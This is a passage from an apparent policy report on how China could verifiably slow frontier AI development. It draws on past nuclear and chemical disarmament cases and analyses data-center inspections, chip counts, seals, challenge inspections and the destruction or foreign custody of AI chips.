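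This check covered completeness as well as correctness, a distinction that PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* draws from the South African case. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Iraq's early declarations were incomplete even where individual entries were accurate.

Records alone probably don't explain why other governments believed South Africa. De Klerk was negotiating an end to white minority rule, and the Cold War, which had helped justify the bombs, was over. Outsiders could see why the government would want to give up the bombs. Saddam, by contrast, remained in power with the same ambitions that had led him to build weapons.

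### North Korea staged demolitions for cameras

On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor, which had produced plutonium for bombs. The United States had agreed to pay about $2.5 million toward the cost. The footage was dramatic, but North Korean engineers connected the reactor to a cooling system that used river water, and it was running again by 2013.

North Korea gave outsiders better evidence through a less visible step in May 2008, when it handed the United States more than 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon. American scientists reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages, which pointed to an undeclared second program. The two sides then failed to agree on how inspectors could check North Korea's declaration, including whether they could take samples. North Korea expelled inspectors in April 2009 and tested its second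 bomb in May. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a new plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

The second demolition came on 24 May 2018, shortly before a summit with President Donald Trump. North Korea collapsed tunnels at Punggye-ri, the site of all six of its nuclear tests, while foreign journalists watched from nearby. It allowed no weapons inspectors, and officials confiscated the journalists' radiation meters. The journalists could see the entrances collapse but not tell how much of each tunnel was gone. In 2022 workers reopened one of the tunnels.

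A state that meant to continue its nuclear program would have lost little from either demolition. North Korea could replace the tower, and after six tests it had less need of the tunnels.

### Libya handed its equipment to its rivals

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. It had never built a nuclear bomb, but had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger and declared only 1,000 to the IAEA, as Pauly recounts in *They Will Laugh at Us*.

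In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, from Libya to Tennessee. A ship took hundreds of tonnes more in March. Because the United States now held these machines, it no longer had to wonder whether Libya would keep them in storage. American and British intelligence had also infiltrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had supplied Libya, so they could compare what arrived with what they knew Khan had sold. Pauly finds that Libya admitted more after the United States and Britain told it what they knew, since it then had less reason to fear that a confession would surprise and anger them.

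Even so, Libya under Muammar Gaddafi never declared some of its chemical weapons. The new authorities reported them after his fall in 2011, and OPCW inspectors confirmed in January 2012 that they included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Foreign officials had wrongly assumed that Libya's chemical declaration was complete, although they had been right about the nuclear equipment they removed.

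### Syria's declaration was incomplete

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed all of them by June 2014, during the country's civil war. Crews neutralized much of the stock aboard an American ship. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, confirmed in January 2016 that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed.

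An OPCW team began examining Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014 and eventually raised 26 issues, most of which remained open a decade later. UN and OPCW investigators also concluded that Syria's government was responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, well after it had supposedly given up its sarin. In 2025, after rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad, the OPCW disclosed that it had information about more than 100 sites that might have been part of the program, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared.

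Syria gave up a large and valuable stockpile of chemical weapons under close supervision while still cheating. The surrender was a costly signal, but it failed to prove restraint because Syria could keep a smaller undeclared supply, and a small amount of sarin is enough for an attack. Similarly, a state could surrender most of its AI chips but hide enough for one large training run.

### Iran accepted continuous monitoring

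The 2015 Iran nuclear deal relied on limits that inspectors could keep checking. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. It also had to ship out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017).

The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps. Iran had removed the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor and filled the openings with concrete. It had also limited its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. This uranium was enriched to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, whereas bombs typically use about 90%.

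Inspectors could follow Iran's whole nuclear supply chain. They tracked uranium from the mills onward, counted and numbered centrifuge rotor tubes, and monitored the equipment that made them. Instruments measured enrichment levels during operation, and electronic seals reported their status to inspectors. To cheat safely, Iran would have needed a second, secret source for nearly every stage. The IAEA (2016) estimated the cost of the extra monitoring at €9.2 million a year, which is roughly the price of 300 H100 chips.

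The United States, Iran's main rival, accepted that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the American official in charge of implementing the deal told a Senate committee in May 2016 that all participants had carried it out. Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018, while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran was within the main limits. He objected that many of those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and inspections could not resolve these objections.

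Many of Iran's concessions were easy to reverse. The surplus centrifuges were stored intact at Natanz under surveillance. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and put some of them back to work. Filling the reactor tubes with concrete was also less final than it looked. Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's nuclear chief, said on television in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for the reactor vessel before filling the original ones. The IAEA had correctly verified that the old vessel was unusable, but this did not show that Iran had no replacement parts.

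The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium by June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, so the stock was almost 49 times the limit. The agency had also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had.

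Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September but did not restore inspections. Iran and the agency signed an agreement on new inspection procedures that month, but Iran declared it void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

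The IAEA now knows less about Iran's program than it did before the deal. In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, it inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

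### Being believed did not keep these states safe

South Africa and North Korea are the only countries in the table that no foreign power later attacked. In 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya had been tricked into disarming and left open to invasion.

The record doesn't show that restraint caused the attacks. Libya's war began with an uprising, and Gaddafi had been years away from a bomb that might have deterred NATO. The United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 because Syria had used chemical weapons. Iran was attacked after it had abandoned the deal's limits. Iraq is the clearest case of a state punished for weapons it no longer had, and its own secrecy was a large part of the reason.

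China could slow its AI work without giving up its nuclear arsenal or its army, so it would also be in a much stronger position. A closer parallel for China is Iraq's experience with sanctions. Iraq accepted long-term UN monitoring in November 1993, hoping for immediate sanctions relief, and received none. If the United States kept its chip export controls after a verified Chinese slowdown, Chinese officials might likewise decide that the inspections had gained them nothing.

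### China already hosts foreign inspectors

China has a long record of admitting inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, reports that the country had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, and many of the others concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total at 710 by March 2025.

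China has received about 25 inspection visits a year for more than a quarter of a century. Its national and local offices already prepare declarations and receive inspectors, so the government would have procedures to build on if it wanted to admit them to data centers. This record also weakens any claim that foreign inspection of Chinese companies is unacceptable in principle.

The number of inspections China has received under the Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker evidence of openness than it seems. A country with a large chemical industry has more plants to inspect, and these were routine visits to sites that China had declared. The convention also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, but no member has ever requested one. The visits have not persuaded China's main rival, the United States, whose State Department has reported that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing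 research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chemical plants and Iranian centrifuges are better comparisons for AI chips than Iraq's missiles, because they also have lawful uses. Finding a hidden missile in Iraq proved a violation because Iraq had no right to own it, but finding an AI chip doesn't by itself prove one. Inspectors in Iran could tell permitted enrichment from forbidden enrichment by measuring one physical quantity, the share of uranium-235. No single measurement distinguishes training an AI model from ordinary use as clearly.

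Models are also much easier to copy than weapons. Libya no longer had its centrifuges once they were shipped to Tennessee, but a state that handed over a model could keep an identical copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with weapon designs, and nobody could prove that South Africa had shredded every copy. However, a design is of little use without enriched uranium, which is hard to make. A copied model needs chips too, but running it takes far fewer than training it did.

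Past computing is also harder to reconstruct than past enrichment. Inspectors could check whether South Africa's uranium accounts balanced, and uranium particles can remain in a building for years, which is why Iraq's engineers removed the soil. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue in the chips. If the operators delete the logs and the model, inspectors who arrive a year later may find only ordinary machines. They would have a better chance of finding out how many chips a state bought, because manufacturers and foreign suppliers have their own records.

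## What could foreign inspectors at data centers establish?

Counting chips is one of the first checks inspectors could begin. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. Secure location-reporting functions inside the chips would take at least two years to develop. The table lists the steps of an inspection regime, based mainly on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

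| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The state declares its sites and chips | A specific claim that others can test | Whether the list is true or complete |
| Inspectors count chips and check serial numbers | The listed chips exist and are where the state says | Chips missing from the list |
| Inspectors compare cabling, power and cooling with the declaration | How many chips the site could run, and whether their network suits large training runs | What the chips are computing |
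| Inspectors seal racks and install cameras | Whether anyone has removed or rewired equipment | What the sealed machines compute while running |
| Inspectors stay or return | Physical changes at the site, and how quickly the state could resume | Whether the state will keep its promise |
| Inspectors demand a visit to an undeclared site | Whether that building holds AI chips now | Every other building |

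### The declaration and the first count

The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to register any AI chips it has in clusters above the 16-H100 limit. The register covers the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The country must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Inspectors then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for how many they need to check. If *M* of the *N* chips on the list are missing, the number of checks that will find at least one missing chip with probability *p* is about

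ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*).

Suppose China declared 2 million chips, close to its estimated total in H100-equivalents, and had secretly removed 10,000 of them. Inspectors would need about 460 random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If 1,000 chips were missing, they would need about 4,600.

The formula assumes that inspectors can tell when a chip is missing, but a fake may fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

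A government could deceive inspectors more convincingly than three smugglers could. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of their guides, look for altered labels and test whether the machines work. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it. This test would be less convincing for Chinese-made chips, because a manufacturer under the state's control might put the same key in two of them.

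Sampling also tests only the state's own list, so it cannot reveal a smuggled chip left off it. Within a declared building, inspectors can look for unlisted chips as well as missing ones. Baker suggests counting the chips in each server room, searching rooms that supposedly contain none, and comparing the building with its floor plan to find hidden rooms. Inspectors would also watch the exits so staff could not move equipment from room to room ahead of them.

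### Cabling, power and cooling

A building's electricity supply and cooling limit how many chips it can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 80,000 of them draw up to 56 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. If a site that declared 40,000 chips had equipment for twice that load, inspectors would have reason to ask why. Spare capacity would not prove cheating, since operators often build ahead of demand. A site with too little power for its declared chips would be more suspicious, because some of those chips would have to be idle or somewhere else.

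Inspectors could learn more about what a site can do from its cabling, because training and inference need different networks. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Answering users' questions requires much less data to leave each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading the operator's code.

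An isolated group of 128 H100s running at 35% of full speed would need about 260 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would give inspectors many chances to notice something. But the method would weaken if developers learned to train across slow connections, and Scher and Thiergart regard progress in such distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. Slow connections also would not stop a laboratory from using existing models to write code or produce training data for its next one.

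The easiest thing for inspectors to verify is that chips are off. The draft treaty requires them to be off wherever other methods cannot give enough assurance about what they are doing. A state that slowed by shutting down whole halls could prove it far more easily than one that capped its training runs, at least for the halls it declared.

### Seals, cameras and resident inspectors

A numbered seal on a server rack shows whether anyone has opened the rack since the inspectors' last visit. The IAEA already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

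AI chips need more attention than stored uranium because some of them fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 80,000 chips would replace about 360 a year, or roughly one a day. Staff would often break seals for legitimate reasons, so somebody would have to watch the repairs.

Inspectors could use cameras for some of this work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera where another can record any attempt to block or alter it. They warn that an operator could replace a live feed with AI-generated video. To guard against this during a video inspection, the inspector could ask staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

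Resident inspectors would be harder to fool than visiting ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes full-time auditors inside organizations that are likely to do forbidden research. Such auditors would help if the state had promised to halt research as well as large training runs.

### What a running chip is computing

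Occasional visits would be a poor way to enforce a training cap. The Horinger site could pass 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours, so inspectors who came every three months would almost certainly miss the run. Even an inspector who was present could not tell by looking at the machines whether they were training a forbidden model or serving chatbot users.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Nuclear inspectors could tell such missiles apart by physical measurement. There is no equivalent test for AI training, so inspectors would have to rely much more on records that the operator controls.

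*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors examine training records and logs of what each chip has done. It concludes that detecting unauthorized training this way would probably require chips designed to keep such logs, and lists doctored logs as a way to evade inspection. Sensors, network taps and staff interviews could provide evidence that depends less on the operator's files.

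*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now. But it also cites Brundage and others, who considered the highest level of assurance not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Inspectors could therefore give a rival good evidence about the number and condition of declared chips, but much weaker evidence about what a busy, fully connected data center is computing.

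### Which nuclear tools carry over to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programs, and discusses three in detail. It rates a database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without any government's consent. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. The paper rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI developers as medium. It rates that of itemized hardware inventories as low, because no international body has the power to demand them.

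These ratings describe how easily people could set up each tool, not how much it would prove. For a closed state, ranking the tools by how much they would prove almost reverses the order. A public database would contain mostly what the state allowed people to publish, and voluntary reports would not be credible until somebody checked them. The inventory makes a count possible, and a state that invited inspectors could agree to provide one.

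Data center inspectors have no direct equivalent of the tools that measure radioactivity or nuclear material, but Krawec recommends comparing three sources, as the IAEA does: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what others publish or pass on. A forged inventory is harder to sustain if it also has to match import records and satellite images.

### Challenge inspections

Inspectors learn little about undeclared sites from routine visits to declared ones. Baker found that an earlier IAEA system, which focused on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Its replacement, which makes it easier to investigate other sites, had no known major failures when Baker reviewed it in 2023.

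The draft AI treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. The state would struggle to remove thousands of chips in that time, though it could delete a model and its logs. Inspectors could still establish a violation, because the treaty forbids even having an undeclared cluster above the size limit.

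Inspectors would need to know where to look. If one of 1,000 suspicious buildings held a secret data center, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. If intelligence agencies narrowed the list to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50%.

The draft also has a serious weakness, because China could block any challenge inspection on its own territory. The executive council must approve each one by consensus, and China would be one of its two initial members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it within 12 hours.

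Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that even a right like this goes unused when the violator has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection. China could go further and give up its veto in advance. This would be a costly signal, because a government with a hidden data center would give others 20 chances a year to find it.

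### Managed access

Few governments would give foreigners unrestricted access to a data center that handles military or commercial secrets. Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors check a particular fact while the host conceals unrelated information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. If it withholds access to something, it must make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

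Data center staff could cover screens and customers' names and lead inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors would choose which racks to examine, and serial numbers and cables would remain visible. These rules would work well for counting chips, provided no large area was permanently off the route. They would not help inspectors learn what the chips were computing, because the screens and files that might show this are among the first things a host would want to hide.

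The draft treaty allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence facilities. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but it also gives a state that wants to cheat an obvious place to do it. A rival might reasonably insist that military data centers stay small, or that inspectors at least count the chips inside.

### Who should do the inspecting?

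The announcing state could admit inspectors from its rival, from a new treaty organization or from an existing one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared these arrangements using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries relied on the countries' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. These figures show which arrangements governments were willing to accept, which may not be the ones that best detected cheating.

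A rival is most likely to believe inspectors from its own staff. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In return for admitting American inspectors, China would probably demand to send its own to American data centers. It would also have more reason to fear espionage from American inspectors than from a neutral body's, and other countries might dismiss an American accusation as political.

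An international organization's findings would be harder to dismiss. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by treaty partners. They favor a new body modeled partly on the OPCW and oppose giving the IAEA responsibility for AI. An existing organization already has trained inspectors and legal procedures, but its staff would know about uranium or chemicals rather than computer networks.

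The draft treaty combines two of these arrangements. A new technical body would coordinate inspections and pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, which would also run their own verification efforts. An American government that distrusted a Chinese announcement would probably care more about having direct access to the evidence than about which organization collected it.

### What would inspections cost?

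The inspectors' workload depends on how many sites China has. Two million H100-equivalents would fill about 25 data centers the size of Horinger, or 200 holding 10,000 each. The number of large sites may lie between these figures, with many smaller ones besides. Four visits a year to each of 200 data centers would come to 800 visits, which would be manageable by existing standards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, and that the OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors.

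Permanent teams would need more people. The table shows the estimated annual pay for a team as large as the one at Votkinsk and for a pair of resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. The estimates use salaries of $130,000, the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for IAEA and OPCW inspectors, and $500,000, the bottom of their range for senior engineers in frontier AI.

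| Arrangement | Inspectors | Cost at $130,000 each | Cost at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 inspectors at each of 25 sites | 750 | $98 million | $375 million |
| 2 inspectors at each of 200 sites | 400 | $52 million | $200 million |

Travel, equipment and support staff might double these figures. Even then, the most expensive version would cost $750 million a year, about 1% of the price of 2 million H100s. Disruption would also be small if inspectors relied on sampling. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day, so 460 checks would take about 0.006% of China's annual computing time. Money is therefore unlikely to be China's main reason for refusing inspections, and paying for them would do little to prove its sincerity.

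### What if the state expels the inspectors?

A state can end inspections at any time, but not secretly. Baker and colleagues note that if a state refused to cooperate, others could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. This would also help with subtler obstruction, such as delaying visas or keeping a hall closed for repairs.

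Expelling inspectors is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a state is cheating. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb a month after it expelled inspectors in 2009, while Iraq had no banned weapons left when it stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. China might send inspectors home because it was about to resume frontier development, or because it had caught one of them spying.

How much warning a rival gets depends on what the state does next and how many chips it can link together. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take roughly 200 days at Horinger, while a cluster as powerful as Colossus 2 could do it in about 11. If inspectors accurately counted the chips and established how they were connected, a rival would know in advance how quickly it would need to respond.

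The warning also works only if the state has to get rid of the inspectors to cheat. If its data centers are running at full capacity with all their cables in place, it may be able to train a forbidden model while the inspectors are still there. If the machines are off and sealed, or divided into small groups with slow connections, the state would first have to break the seals or rewire the racks, and it would have to let the inspectors see this or send them away.

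## How could a state prove that it has destroyed or moved its chips?

A closed state can switch its AI chips off, gather them at monitored sites, send them abroad or destroy them. Each step is harder to reverse than the one before. How much any of them proves depends on how many chips the state has and how quickly it can get more.

### How many chips does China have?

At the end of 2025, China had AI chips with roughly as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that legal imports and Chinese factories supplied about 1.2 million of these H100-equivalents, and that smugglers brought in most of the rest. The legal imports included almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. China imported these H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and together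 they had only about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two higher estimates. One of the newsletter's analysts added up chip supplies and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The first figure includes chips that Chinese customers rent through Western cloud services, which China could not scrap.

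Huawei is becoming China's dominant domestic supplier of AI chips. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output but a large addition to China's stock. If few older chips leave service, the total could approach 3 million by the end of the year.

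Future imports are harder to predict. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed.

### Switching chips off

Inspectors can verify a shutdown with simple equipment. They can seal the circuit breakers, read the electricity meters and watch staff disconnect the power cables. Satellites provide a partial check between visits. Epoch AI estimates that the computers at Huawei's Horinger site can draw 170 megawatts, and its analysts have seen water vapor above the cooling towers. Vapor above a site that was supposed to be off would be a reason to send inspectors back.

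In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats a shutdown as a last resort for states that do not trust any method of monitoring chips in use. A shutdown is expensive because the state also loses ordinary AI services. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or about $31,250 each. If the chips lose their value evenly over four years, keeping 100,000 H100s idle wastes about $780 million a year.

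The state could break the seals and restore power within days, so a shutdown adds little to breakout time. The state could lengthen breakout time more by removing the network switches that large training runs need and storing them abroad.

A long shutdown is harder to reverse because idle chips become outdated. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued for three years, the world would be adding computing power almost 16 times as fast as when the shutdown began. The state could switch its old machines back on, but it would be much further behind its rivals.

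### Gathering chips at monitored sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, gives each country 120 days to gather clusters above the treaty's limit of 16 H100s in declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

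To verify a move, inspectors could travel with the chips, compare serial numbers at both ends and record who had custody along the way. The move would be a good opportunity to cheat, because trucks full of chips would have a legitimate reason to be on the road. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. They warn that this would give a state more chances to hide chips.

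Gathering chips does not reduce the state's computing power, and it could even shorten breakout time, because large training runs are easier with many chips in one place. But a rival would know which buildings to watch, and the state would have to take thousands of chips out past cameras and inspectors to reverse the step.

Scher and colleagues add that concentrated chips are easier for others to disable if the state breaks the agreement. Gathering chips costs relatively little money, but the signal is stronger than that expense alone would make it, because the state gives its rivals a short list of targets to sabotage or bomb. A government that planned to cheat would have more reason to expect such an attack. But an honest government might also refuse to gather its chips, particularly if it thought its rival might attack without proof of a violation.

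### Moving chips to another country

Under Patell and Guest's proposal, a state would house chips abroad and use them remotely, and the chips would serve as a deposit that it would forfeit after a breach. If the host were an open state, outsiders could also check the chips more easily, because inspectors, journalists and courts there would not need the announcing state's permission.

Moving chips does not stop anyone from training models on them. Chinese customers already use data centers abroad, which American rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. The host would therefore have to count the chips and also either limit what they could do or monitor their use.

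The effect of moving chips abroad on breakout time depends on how many stay at home. Suppose China moved 1.8 million of its 2 million H100-equivalents abroad and the host then cut off access. Huawei would need about two years to replace them at its 2026 production rate. China could recover the original chips sooner only if the host gave them back or lost control of them.

A small deposit of chips would not deter much cheating. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100-equivalents are worth about $3.1 billion, roughly a quarter of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. If a state that cheated had a 70% chance of being caught, its expected loss would be $2.2 billion, and a government that hoped to lead the world in AI would probably expect to gain more than that. A deposit of 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be worth $56 billion and would raise the expected loss to $39 billion.

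The deposit would also matter less over time unless the state kept adding to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a deposit of constant size would have lost two-thirds of its share of the total that year.

### Who could host the chips?

Both sides would have to believe that the host country would seize the chips if a breach were proven, and would leave them alone otherwise. If the United States were the host, it would trust itself to seize them, but China would fear that it might invent a pretext or spy on the work. If the host were a close Chinese partner such as Russia, the United States would doubt that it would seize the chips. The United States did accept Iran sending most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, but Iran was giving that uranium up, whereas China would expect to keep using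 its chips.

A country with ties to both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland, might be more acceptable if it had enough electricity. Malaysia has large data centers, but it would be a poor custodian if it cannot account for the chips leaving its territory. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with large-scale smuggling.

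Any country that hosted China's chips would gain leverage over China. The host could threaten to cut off the chips during an unrelated trade dispute or demand higher fees for electricity. Washington could also press the host to seize the chips without good evidence of cheating. China could reduce these risks by dividing the chips among several countries and requiring an international panel to approve any seizure. However, if China did cheat, each extra approval would give it more time and another chance to block the seizure.

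The United States might try to confiscate smuggled chips once they left China. Unless the United States promised not to, China would have a reason to leave those chips, up to a third of its stock, out of the arrangement.

### Destroying chips in front of witnesses

Witnesses need to examine the chips before anyone destroys them. They would match each serial number to the state's register, switch on a random sample to confirm that the chips work, and then watch a machine shred the whole batch. If 1% of the chips were fake or already broken, testing about 230 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

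The draft treaty forbids states from destroying chips without oversight. Scher and colleagues would also count broken chips as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. Otherwise, a state could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Nvidia chips have been found to fail at a rate of 0.45% a year, at which a stock of 2 million would produce 9,000 broken chips annually. A state that hid 9,000 working H100s this way could use them to pass 10^24 FLOP in less than four days.

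The draft also bans salvaging parts without permission. Witnesses should watch the memory especially closely, since a shortage of fast memory is the main limit on Huawei's production.

Destroying 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price, not counting the value of the services they would have provided. A Chinese owner might have to pay between $4.7 billion and $6.3 billion to replace them, because Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The Horinger site, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, cost an estimated $6.4 billion including buildings and power equipment. At that rate, a new site with 100,000 would cost about $7.9 billion.

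A partial cut adds less to breakout time than its size suggests. The table shows how long China would need to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 if it linked all its remaining chips and ran them at 35% of their theoretical speed.

| H100-equivalents left | Reduction from 2 million | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | None | 8 days |
| 200,000 | 90% | 12 weeks |
| 46,000 | 98% | 1 year |
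| 20,000 | 99% | 2.3 years |

The real times would be longer. Chips in different cities are hard to link, and Epoch AI expects developers to use Huawei's chips less efficiently than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature. Even so, a state that had destroyed 90% of its chips could still do frontier training if nobody monitored the rest. It could also keep using its existing models.

### Keep the chips or scrap them?

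Scher and colleagues decided against scrapping existing chips. They accept that destruction would lengthen breakout time, but they think that monitoring is feasible and that the extra time is not clearly worth losing useful AI services. Letting members keep their chips also gives other countries a reason to join.

The argument for monitoring chips instead of destroying them depends on the rival trusting the monitoring. That trust is hard to establish when the state is closed and inspectors cannot easily tell what a busy data center is computing. The case for destruction is strongest for chips at military sites that foreign inspectors cannot enter. At commercial data centers, the state could shut the chips down first and restart them if the two sides later agreed on a way to monitor them.

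### Why new chips matter more than old ones

Destroying chips proves little about a slowdown if no one counts the replacements. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would replace 100,000 destroyed H100-equivalents in about six weeks. Even if China destroyed 1.8 million, Huawei could replace them in about two years.

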